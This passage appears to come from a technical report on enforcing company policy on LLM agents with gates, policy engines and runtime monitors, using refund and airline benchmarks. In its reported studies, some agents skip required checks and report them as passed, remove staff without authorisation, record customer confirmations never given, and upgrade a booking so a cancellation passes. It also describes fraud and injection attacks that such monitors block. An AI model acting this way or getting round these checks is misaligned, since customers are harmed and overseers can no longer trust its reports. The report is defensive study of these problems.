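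Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, compared free-text tool descriptions with formal schemas, which specify each tool's arguments and their types. Schemas reduced the number of calls that broke the interface's rules, but not the number of well-formed calls that were wrong for the situation. The evidence is limited because the pilot used only one model, which completed no tasks under any condition.

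### A refund function for R2 and R4

The following function enforces R2, and it enforces R4 for as long as the payment provider remembers the request key:

```python
def submit_refund(amount_cents):
    order_id, request_id = current_request()   # from the application, not the model

    with db.transaction():
        order = db.lock_order(order_id)        # other refunds on this order wait
        refund = db.find_refund(request_id)

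        if refund is None:
            left = order.paid_cents - order.refunded_cents
            if not 0 < amount_cents <= left:   # R2
                return error(f"At most {left} cents can still be refunded.")
            order.refunded_cents += amount_cents
            refund = db.add_refund(request_id, order_id, amount_cents)
        elif refund.amount_cents != amount_cents:
            return error("This request already has a refund of another amount.")

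    return payments.send(refund, key=request_id)   # R4
```

The model supplies only the amount. Locking the order makes a second refund on it wait, so two open cases can't both start from the same remaining balance. The function records the refund before it sends any money. If it crashes between those steps, a retry finds the record and sends the same payment with the same key.

The provider then has to recognise the key. According to *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe saves the first result for each key, returns it when the key is sent again, and reports an error if the request details have changed. But Stripe can delete keys after 24 hours, and it treats a repeat after deletion as a new request. A production version would therefore record each completed payment and check the status of any older unfinished refund with the provider before sending it again.

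It would also have to release the reserved amount if the bank permanently rejects the payment, but it shouldn't do so while the outcome is unknown. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) follows the same principle in a system that checks agents' tool calls. The system reserves a single-use action before the tool runs and keeps the reservation until the outcome is clear.

Checking an argument's type enforces neither R2 nor R4. In Stripe's *Create a refund*, the amount is a positive integer, so 6,000 cents ($60) is valid whether the order has $100 or $50 left to refund. The refund breaks R2 only if $50 is left, and that balance depends on earlier refunds, which are not part of the argument. Stripe checks the balance separately and returns an error if the refund exceeds it. The retailer could write the current balance into the schema as a maximum, but a refund from another case could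 make that figure wrong before the call runs. A type helps even less with R4, because it describes one call at a time and a duplicate is as valid as the original.

The test for R2 doesn't enforce R4 either, because a duplicate refund can fit within the amount paid. Wix's *Prevent unintended refunds* describes a safeguard in which the caller can state how much the merchant had already refunded, and the server rejects the request if that figure is out of date. This stops a program that resends the same request. An agent that looks up the order again before retrying would supply the new figure and issue a second refund, so an identifier fixed by the application is safer.

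### Four gates on an airline benchmark

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested gates in front of permissive tools on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's cancellation tool, for example, may check only that a booking exists and then cancel it, even if the fare rules forbid cancellation. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini and attempted each task five times, and 78% of its observed failures were silent.

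The researchers then wrote four gates in ordinary code. They reject:

- cancellations that the rules on fares, timing, insurance or flown segments forbid;
- baggage changes that miscount the free bags or remove bags against policy;
- changes to the number of passengers;
- changes to any record that the agent hasn't read during the session.

The gates can read the database, and they return a reason when they refuse a call.

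| Agent | Attempts per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, replication | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain for gpt-4o-mini was almost the same in the replication, so it is unlikely to be the result of lucky runs. However, the replication reused the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how the gates would perform on new ones. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate fired, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The size of the gain also depends on the mix of requests. On eight tasks chosen because they provoke violations, the gain was 30 points.

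The evidence for gpt-5.2 is weaker because the researchers did not repeat that test, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Still, the gates also rejected changes proposed by this stronger model in 43 of the 250 runs, though some of those rejections may have been mistaken.

The gates made gpt-4o-mini more consistent too. Without them, its score fell from 29.6% at pass^1 to 8.0% at pass^5, about a quarter of its single-attempt score. With them, it fell from 42.0% to 26.0%, about three fifths. In one task that shows why, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. The gate read the booking in the database, so the customer's false information did not affect the check.

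*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a separate test on the same airline, with its own set of rules. Its gate blocked 33 calls, 14 of them cancellations, in 24 runs. Success rose by 15 points, and the share of runs with a wrongful change to the data fell by 19 points. Two independently written sets of gates therefore helped in this airline, but neither test shows that other businesses would gain as much.

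The benchmark's online shop served as a control because many of its tools already enforce the rules themselves. On eight shop tasks, adding gates lowered the number of successes from 40 to 37 out of 64 runs, a difference that chance could explain. Much of the drop came from a coding mistake in one gate, which blocked corrected retries. Repeating a rule that the tool already enforces brings little benefit and creates another place for errors.

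But a tool can be self-enforcing for one rule and permissive for another. The shop's tools, for example, don't check that the customer has confirmed a return, and the refund function above enforces R2 but is entirely permissive about R1. The retailer therefore has to check separately for each rule whether the tool enforces it.

### Correct and mistaken blocks

The researchers audited the gates by comparing each rejected call with the task's reference solution. A rejection counted as correct if the reference solution did not contain the call. The audit included a fifth gate, for changes to basic economy bookings, that was not in the main test.

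| Gate | Firings | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read before change | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes and only two forbidden ones. Average success still rose by 12 points with the gate in place, so an airline that looked only at the average would have missed this fault and refused many customers changes they were entitled to.

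*Reason Less, Verify More* attributes nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but its test of removing one gate at a time supports this only weakly. Removing the cancellation gate from the set of five lowered success by 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6. Success rose by 4 points without the passenger gate, even though that gate never blocked an action by mistake. Differences this small may be noise, or a correct block may sometimes disrupt the agent's work on the rest of the task.

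When a gate crashed in this experiment, the system allowed the call, a design known as *failing open*. The researchers chose this design so that faulty gates would not block legitimate calls. Failing open would be dangerous for R1, because a fraudster who found an input that crashed the gate could get a refund without an identity check.

Sankar and colleagues chose the opposite, *failing closed*, so their system rejects a call whenever it can't complete the check. It stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, 72 of them because of faults in the component that links the checks to the benchmark. The retailer would do better with this design for refunds, with staff handling the stopped cases.

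### What agents do after a rejection

In one airline task, gpt-4o-mini failed all five attempts, repeatedly proposing calls that a gate rejected. gpt-5.2 succeeded less often than before on three tasks in which gates fired.

Sankar and colleagues measured more closely how agents recover from blocked calls, using five Qwen models on τ²-bench's airline, shop and phone company tasks. Checks reduced the number of calls carried out in violation of the coded policy from at least 33 to zero. But the success rate fell from 72.7% without checks to 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call had not run. When the agent was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint, the rate was 70.9%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate without checks.

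Forbidden changes were rare in these runs, which may explain why blocking them did not raise the success rate as it had for gpt-4o-mini. The 33 calls came from 28 of about 1,390 runs, whereas gates had fired in a third of gpt-4o-mini's runs.

When a call was refused without an explanation, agents often tried again. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions without explanations, and 144 blocked calls for 104 actions with them. Across all five models, explanations raised the share of denied actions that the agent later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Not all of the remaining actions were failures, because the right response to a forbidden request is often to drop it.

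### ToolGuard: checks generated from a written policy

Someone had to write each of those airline gates by hand. ToolGuard, a system from IBM Research, generates such checks from a policy document. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads the policy and the tool descriptions, and assigns each policy statement to the tools it governs. It adds supporting quotations and examples of requests that comply with the statement or violate it.
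2. A person reviews and edits the result.
3. A model turns the examples into tests, then writes a checking function for each tool. It revises the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.
4. When the agent is running, each function checks a proposed call before the tool runs. It can read the arguments, the conversation and the company's data. If it finds a violation, it blocks the call and explains why.

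For the retailer, the sentence behind R3 would go to the refund tool, and "a clerk approves her own $700 refund" would become a test case that the function must reject. The paper treats the review as optional, but the software's PyPI page, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, requires it because the model's output can vary.

The evaluation supports that caution. GPT-4o found 77% of the policy passages that apply to each tool, and 88% of the passages it returned were correct. If it misses a passage and the reviewer doesn't notice, the rule gets no check. Irrelevant policies in the same document made the results worse. The researchers also wrote 61 tests for the six tools that change data. Checks written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of them on average when a person had assigned the policies to tools, and 75% when GPT-4o had. Many failures came from code errors that stopped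 a check before it finished, so a company using ToolGuard also has to decide whether to allow or block the action when that happens.

Zwerdling and colleagues then ran an agent on 22 airline tasks from the original τ-bench in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Success on a single attempt rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks completed in all ten attempts rose from 5 to 11. Showing the model the policy again before every action raised that number only to 6. This comparison is useful because *Reason Less, Verify More* did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well as its gates.

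The result has two weaknesses. Princeton HAL notes that nearly half of the original airline tasks have known faults. Also, all 22 customers asked for something forbidden, so the test couldn't measure how many legitimate requests ToolGuard would block.

Generated rules can block actions that the policy allows or even requires. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a similar system around a fixed vocabulary of conditions and counted the errors. Given an instruction to authenticate the customer first, a model produced a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past it. Another policy required agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that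 the agent had completed successfully.

Simple checks that don't use a model can find the first kind of fault, for example by testing whether a rule blocks the only tool that can satisfy it. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. Replaying old conversations exposed the reversed payment rule. With the remaining rules enforced, the share of the agent's data-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also made far fewer data-changing calls overall, down from 353 to 116.

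NOMOS checks each tool call in microseconds. For comparison, its developers rebuilt a published design in which a second model reads the conversation before each change. That design required 347 extra model calls in 250 airline runs and increased the average running time by 74%.

A generated check also needs protection from the people who operate it. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes ToolGuard as a component in a visual tool for building agents. The component has a setting that turns it off, and the agent's tools then run without any of the checks. The retailer should restrict access to that setting as tightly as permission to change R1 itself.

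### What checks on single actions miss

A gate checks only the calls that the agent proposes, so R5 needs a timer to catch a missing call. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that ToolGuard likewise doesn't detect when an agent fails to cancel a flight as the policy requires.

An agent can also skip a required step and still leave the final data correct. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined τ²-bench runs with perfect scores and found 11 instances in which the agent did its own arithmetic instead of using the required calculator. In the paper's example, the agent added $248 and $259 correctly. A gate could require a calculator result before a payment, but not before the agent quotes a price in conversation.

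These checks miss misleading statements for the same reason. Sankar and colleagues also tested attacks that do harm through the agent's reply. These succeeded in 30.2% of customer service and travel runs with checks on tool calls, compared with 41.0% without. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long instructions, some agents skipped a required check and carried on as if it had passed. One agent, using GPT-5.5, removed a member of staff without authorisation and reported this as required work. The retailer can reduce the damage by having the payment system send its own confirmation, with the amount from the database, but the agent could still tell a customer that a rejected refund is on its way.

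A gate on the last step can also approve a conversation that went wrong earlier. Suppose the agent reads out a customer's address and past orders, then checks the caller's identity, then pays a refund. The gate for R1 allows the payment because the check has happened by then. A second gate could protect the order records, but it would have to allow any lookup the identity check needs, or it would create the same deadlock as the authentication rule in NOMOS. *PolicyGuide* (2026) notes that the customer has to carry out some of the required actions in τ²-bench's phone company tasks. Those actions don't pass through the agent's tools, so a gate on the agent's calls can't enforce their order.

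Finally, *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. The retailer's two $300 refunds are an example if the retailer intends R3 to apply to their total. To stop the second refund, a gate has to add it to earlier refunds on the order. If the customer can split a claim across two orders, the gate has to include refunds on both.

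## Experiments with policy engines and monitors that track history

A gate can stop the second of two $300 refunds only if it has access to a record of the first. The airline gates read such facts from the database, and each gate had its own code. A *policy engine* is a component outside the model that decides requests by rules written in a formal language, so the retailer can keep R1 and R3 in one place and test them separately from the tools. Some engines decide each request from its attributes alone, while others also use the history of the run.

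### One request or the whole run

A refund request's attributes include the requester, the order and the amount, but not whether the customer has passed an identity check.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attributes are misleading. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, then copies a confidential inventory into the report and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, so an engine that judges only the command must return the same decision both times.

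Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, has rules that permit or forbid a single request based on who makes it, the action, the resource and any context the application supplies. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the company's platform for running agents, can apply these rules to tool calls at a gateway. Sistla and colleagues class Cedar as stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between requests. They also cite a 2026 monitor from Amazon that does use past events.

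A stateless engine can still enforce R1 if other software turns the history into an attribute. Before each refund request reaches Cedar, the retailer's application could look up whether the customer passed the identity check and add the result to the context. The rule is then one line long, but its guarantee depends on the code that looks up the result. If the agent supplies that value instead, the rule has the same weakness as the earlier `identity_verified` field, which the agent could set itself.

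### R1 and R3 as a state machine

A monitor that tracks history can enforce both rules with three states per case:

| State | Refund of $500 or less | Refund above $500 | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Block | Block | A successful identity check leads to Verified |
| Verified | Allow | Block | Approval by someone other than the requester leads to Approved |
| Approved | Allow | Allow for the approved amount | Paying the approved refund leads back to Verified |

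The return to Verified prevents the agent from using one approval for two payments. The monitor also has to store the requester's name and the approved amount, because the states don't contain them. To track an approval that arrives before the identity check, the monitor would need a fourth state. This monitor ignores such approvals, which is slightly stricter than R1 and R3 require.

Suppose the agent enters a $540 refund in each of two cases, which makes it the requester in both:

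| Event | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| The customer passes the identity check | Unverified to Verified | Unverified to Verified |
| An approval of $540 arrives | It comes from a manager: Verified to Approved | It comes from the agent's own account: still Verified |
| The agent calls `issue_refund` for $540 | The monitor allows the call: Approved to Verified | The monitor blocks the call: still Verified |

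The last call is the same in both cases, and only the history differs. A blocked call leaves the state unchanged, so in the second case the agent can still ask a manager and try again. The machine follows R3's wording and treats each refund separately, so it would let two refunds of $300 through.

### AgentSpec: trigger, condition, response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In this language, R3 might look like this:

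```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    amount_above_500
    !approved_by_someone_else
enforce
    stop
end
```

The conditions in AgentSpec's rules are Python functions that receive the user's request and the run so far, so they can use history. AgentSpec evaluates rules before an action, after a change in the agent's surroundings, or when the agent finishes. If every condition in a rule is true, AgentSpec can end the run, ask the user, carry out a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. Asking the user would suit R3 badly because the user of a refund agent is often the customer who wants the money. Having the model reconsider would also suit it badly because the model may still issue the refund.

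Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on programming, household robots and driving, but not on a business process. In the programming test, an agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share is 91%, in line with the paper's "over 90%", if we exclude two categories in which none of the programs contained the fault the instruction had asked for. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless. In a refund system, each such false alarm would delay a customer or give a clerk extra work.

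Without the rules, the simulated robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a hazard category; with them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every breach of traffic law.

### Agent-C: checks while the model generates a call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed Agent-C for order rules. Its language has expressions such as `Before` and `After`, and a rule can refer to the output of an earlier call or to data held by a tool. R1 would look roughly like this:

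```
before(
    issue_refund(order=o), True,
    v: verify_identity(customer=c),
    output(v) == "passed" && state(owner(o)) == c
)
```

The last condition requires the verified customer to own the order. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "every" and "some":

∀t (refund(t) → ∃t′ < t (passed_check(t′) ∧ customer(t′) = owner(order(t)))).

In words, for every refund at step t, the owner of the order passed an identity check at an earlier step t′.

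When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run. A solver then checks whether any continuation of that record could satisfy all the rules. If none could, the call can't go ahead. This test also handles rules about later actions. Under "after closing a case, send a notice", the agent may close the case because it can still send the notice. If the agent tries to end the session without sending one, Agent-C marks the ending as an error but doesn't send the notice itself. The rules refer to the order of calls and not to the time of day, so they can't express the 24-hour limit in R5.

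With open models, whose token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C checks the type of each argument as the model produces it and runs the solver when the call is complete. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes its tokens and has the model generate another call. Providers of closed models don't expose all the probabilities, so with those models Agent-C rejects the whole call if it breaks a rule and prompts the model again. If the retries run out, Agent-C records an error for the model to read at its next turn.

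The test used the 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks of the original τ-bench, each run three times. Conformance is the share of runs with no violation of the coded rules, and success also requires completing the task.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
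| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row. The success rates of the two stronger models rose by between 1.5 and 5 percentage points, and that of Qwen3-32B doubled. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded slightly more often with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C, but only 79.3% of those AgentSpec runs conformed.

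The researchers also wrote 17 attacks for each business. In one, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. The policy in the prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal. Without Agent-C, the model did what the attacker wanted in 29% of runs on the shop attacks, while no attack succeeded with Agent-C.

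### Soteria: a plan checked before the first call

An engineer can check the retailer's workflow diagram before any customer uses it, but an ordinary agent has no diagram to check. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) restores part of this advantage by having the model write a workflow plan for each request in a small formal language. The plan consists of steps, tool calls and conditions for moving between steps.

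Suppose an airline customer wants to cancel a booking. The model's plan looks up the booking, calculates its age, and cancels if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The policy also forbids cancellation once the customer has flown any part of the trip, and the plan contains no check for this. A program verifier called Dafny then examines every path through the plan for three properties:

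- Every tool call meets the tool's stated preconditions.
- The plan can't get stuck at an intermediate step.
- Every path obeys the policy.

It finds a path that reaches the cancellation without the required check, so it rejects the plan. The model receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiment. A refund plan without an identity check would fail in the same way.

The model that carries out the plan can still depart from it, so Soteria also has a runtime monitor. If the agent tries to cancel too soon, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing check. Once the agent runs the check and the result shows that no flight has been flown, the monitor allows the cancellation. The agent also has a shrinking flowchart of the remaining steps, which helps it recover after a blocked call. In a stricter mode, the agent may make only the calls in the plan.

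He and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks from τ²-bench, plus 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and file-handling jobs. They tested four models with Soteria, and compared it with the same models under no control, a second model acting as judge, AgentSpec, and another rule-based monitor. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Tasks | Soteria | Best alternative, completed without a violation | Best alternative, all completed tasks |
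|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 70.0% | 43.0% | 61.0% |
| Shop | 56.8% | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| Toolathlon | 14.0% | 5.2% | 19.8% |
| Average | 46.9% | 27.5% | 40.4% |

Soteria's reported success rate is 1.7 times that of the best baselines (46.9 versus 27.5). This success rate counts a completed task as a failure if the agent broke a rule along the way. That is sensible for a refund, but it means that part of Soteria's advantage comes from the rules themselves. If all completed tasks count, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and on Toolathlon the best alternative completes more tasks on average than Soteria does.

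The baselines were also weak. The models ran with low reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 without controls completed only 53.5% of the shop tasks. It often gathered all the facts for an exchange and then transferred the customer to a person. In a different test of the same shop, with three other strong models, agents without enforcement averaged 86.3%, which leaves much less for a plan to improve.

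Most of the main results come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated one comparison five times, on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and at most three attempts at a plan. Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of the tasks and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per 50-task run. The evidence that Soteria prevents violations is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it completes more tasks than AgentSpec.

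Checking the plan in advance did little by itself to prevent violations. With Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, there were 27 violations with an unchecked plan, 24 with a checked plan, and 22 with a checked plan assembled from reusable parts. Adding the runtime monitor eliminated the remaining violations and raised success from 38% to 62%. The retailer would need the monitor either way, and could use the plan to help finish the job.

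### Rules about where data came from, and other additions

A refund can follow the right order of steps and still use an account number that a fraudster put in an email. FORGE, the system in Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, can express rules about such cases. It records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. Its rules are in Datalog, a database language in which one conclusion can feed another:

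```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule blocks an outgoing message if untrusted text influenced it and it may contain secret data. Other rules carry both labels forward through any number of steps. The retailer could write a similar rule to block refunds whose destination came from the customer's message.

FORGE treats everything in a model's input as a possible influence on its output, which makes such rules cautious. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read, Palumbo and colleagues reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. With customer service rules, by contrast, average success on τ²-bench rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop.

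*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines policies as patterns of permitted tool calls. If a user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, and then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list. Sapien compiles the pattern into an automaton and stores these values alongside its states, much as the refund monitor stores the approved amount. A language model writes a new policy for each task using only the user's request and the tool documentation, so text the agent reads later can't normally change the policy.

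To test Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and looked for any permitted series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On all of Toolathlon, where attacks misuse tools that the task needs, they ruled out 65%, compared with 32% for a simple list of permitted tools. But Sapien treats the user's request as trusted, which suits a personal assistant better than a retailer's refund desk, where the user may be committing fraud. R1 and R3 therefore have to come from the retailer.

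Tether applies labels to files and network addresses. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the system, records what the command does, and holds back outgoing requests until the policy engine decides. In the status report example, the copied report becomes confidential, so Tether blocks the second upload. Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They proved, for instance, that adding a permissive rule can't override a prohibition, and that a blocked action leaves the security state unchanged.

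In tests with coding agents, Tether blocked all the attacks within its scope and stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs on two benchmarks. Its scope excludes detailed tracking of database queries and background services, although Tether can block access to them altogether. Most of the retailer's refund data would be in a database, so Tether suits the company's software engineers better than its refund agent.

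*Solver-aided checking* uses a constraint solver to decide whether an action fits the rules, as Agent-C does. A solver can also work out what could still happen, such as whether the run can still finish without breaking a rule. Checking a simple rule about the order of actions doesn't require this. Soteria uses a solver on its plans but checks actual calls by searching the record of the run, which is faster.

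### What "100% conformance" covers

Agent-C and Soteria both reached 100% because their monitors block every call that would break a coded rule. This is a different kind of result from 3,000 clean tests of an unrestricted agent, because the rules will also hold in untested tasks if the monitor's code is correct and every call passes through it. More test runs can reveal faults in the software, but they can't show that the rules match what the company intended.

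One of Soteria's examples shows how the two can differ. An agent without controls upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. Soteria calls this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But its formula for eligibility requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class, an insured booking or one of two other conditions. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and checked for flown flights would appear to satisfy the formula, so the monitor would count the same workaround as conformance.

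The coded rules also cover only part of the policy. For Soteria, the researchers went through each policy clause by clause, looking for rules about changes to data that a record of tool calls could test. This excludes rules about what an agent tells a customer, and many of the breaches in CXBench were of that kind. An agent could score 100% on Soteria's measure without ever telling a bank customer to confirm a dispute in writing.

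The recorded events can also be wrong. The policies in τ-bench require the customer's confirmation before some changes, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records that the customer agreed. If the agent calls this tool without asking the customer, the record contains a false confirmation and the monitor allows the change. A button that the customer presses would be better evidence. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the facts it receives are accurate.

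AgentSpec also uses deterministic checks, yet its conformance in Soteria's airline and shop tests ranged from 62% to 91%. For these tests, He and colleagues translated their own rules into AgentSpec's format. Kamath and colleagues argue that AgentSpec can't express conditions on the data behind the tools, which may explain part of the shortfall. Both papers promote a rival system, and neither shows how well AgentSpec's developers would have written the same rules.

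### Wrong, conflicting and generated rules

He and colleagues corrected wrongly coded rules and added missing ones while auditing their results. This is good practice for a company, but it means the final rules had already been corrected using the test tasks. The retailer should expect a similar round of corrections and set aside some past cases to test the corrected version.

Most of these systems can use rules drafted by a language model. In two of their tests, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for AgentSpec from a tenth of the risky cases. The rules stopped 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. For the robot, the paper reports that the rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but it gives the same figure for precision and reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall is normally the share of risky cases that a rule catches, so the lower figure is safer to rely on. For driving,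 where o1 had no examples, its rules prevented a breach in five of eight scenarios.

Some of the generated rules were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files named in the examples, not similar ones. Another was too broad and banned the robot from pouring any liquid, so it couldn't water a houseplant. The equivalent for the retailer would be a rule that blocks only the scam in the examples, or one that blocks every refund to a customer who has changed address.

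Kamath and colleagues had better results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rules for the online shop gave the same conformance and success as hand-written ones when Qwen3-8B was the agent. This doesn't show that the two sets of rules are equivalent, since the tasks may not include a case where they differ. Palumbo and colleagues state that a model's translation carries no guarantee. They recommend checking that every requirement in the policy has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy.

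Correct rules can also conflict. Suppose the retailer allows loyal customers refunds of up to $1,000 without a second signature, while R3 forbids this above $500. In FORGE and Tether, a prohibition overrides a permission, so a loyal customer's $800 refund waits for approval. The outcome is predictable and safe, but the retailer may not have intended it.

Two prohibitions can be harder to reconcile. If refunds may go only to the original card and never to a cancelled card, the widow returning her late husband's camera can't get her money back once his card is cancelled. A solver that looks for contradictions won't find one, because never paying her satisfies both rules. The retailer would find the problem by testing whether each common type of customer can still get a refund.

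An engine also needs a default for requests that no rule covers. If the retailer adds a voucher tool and forgets to write a rule for it, a default of "allow" lets the agent issue vouchers unchecked, while "block" makes the tool unusable until someone writes the rule. Cedar blocks by default, which is the better choice for anything that moves money.

### Delay, upkeep and control of the policy

Checking a rule takes very little time compared with running a model. AgentSpec's conditions took one to three milliseconds to check, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

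The longer delays come from extra work by models. Sapien needed 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task to write its policy. Soteria's planner typically added half a second to three seconds to each conversation turn, and the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from $0.32 to $0.80. With Agent-C, the average τ-bench task using Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds instead of 333. The retailer could avoid most of this delay and cost by writing R1 and R3 once and checking them without a planner.

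Writing rules for a small set of tools takes little work. In a few hours per benchmark, He and colleagues wrote 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. However, those policies were already complete documents, and nobody changed the tools afterwards. In one of Sapien's failures, a generated policy used the wrong name for an argument, so the real argument had no restriction. A correct rule can fail in the same way if a developer later renames a field. If the retailer's tool switches from dollars to cents and the rule isn't updated, a $500 threshold for a second signature will become $5. Comparing the rules with the tool definitions at every release would catch a renamed field, but only a test with a real amount would catch the change of unit.

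Anyone who can edit the policy can switch off R3 without touching the refund function. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE's guarantee doesn't cover policies that let an agent change its own rules. The retailer should therefore store the policy where the agent's account can't write to it, including through a coding agent with access to the same repository. It can also apply R3's principle to the policy itself by requiring a second person to approve each change. If the log records which version of the policy was in force for each decision, an auditor can later establish which threshold applied to a $600 refund.

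## Experiments with the order of steps kept in code or a graph

A monitor can block a refund that comes too early, but the agent still has to work out what to do next. Code or a graph can also set the order of the steps, as a workflow engine does, so that the model only works within them. Salesforce's Agent Graph and Microsoft's fixed workflows follow this design, but neither company has published a controlled comparison with an agent that chooses its own steps. Three experiments come closer to such a comparison.

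### Translating old programs with a fixed sequence

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares two versions of a system that differ only in what controls the order of steps. Both versions used the same models, prompts and tools to translate the same programs from a standard COBOL test suite. In the fixed version, code applied the model's translation, validated it and ran the tests in a set order, with a limit on retries. In the other, the model chose which tool to use next, when to retry and when to stop.

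| Model | Test cases correct, fixed sequence | Test cases correct, model in control | Runs that passed every test, fixed sequence | Runs that passed every test, model in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

The fixed sequence passed slightly more test cases, and its worst runs were slightly better too. But more runs produced a program that passed every test when the model was in control. Longer retrying may explain this, because the model-controlled runs also used far more tokens. On complex programs, each success took about 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens with the model in control and 400,000 to 700,000 with the fixed sequence. For programs that read and write sequential files, a success cost more than $140 with the model in control and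 about $40 with the fixed sequence. At those prices, a company could rerun the fixed sequence on its failures and still save money, although some programs might fail every time.

The small differences in accuracy deserve little weight, because the translated programs passed more tests than the COBOL originals did (9,006 and 8,986 against 8,886). That shouldn't happen if the tests measure only whether a translation behaves like its original. The difference in cost is much larger and harder to dismiss. The study therefore supports only part of Qi and colleagues' category-error argument, because a model that controlled the order of steps did this job about as well as code did, but cost up to three and a half times as much.

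### Travel plans from a coded workflow

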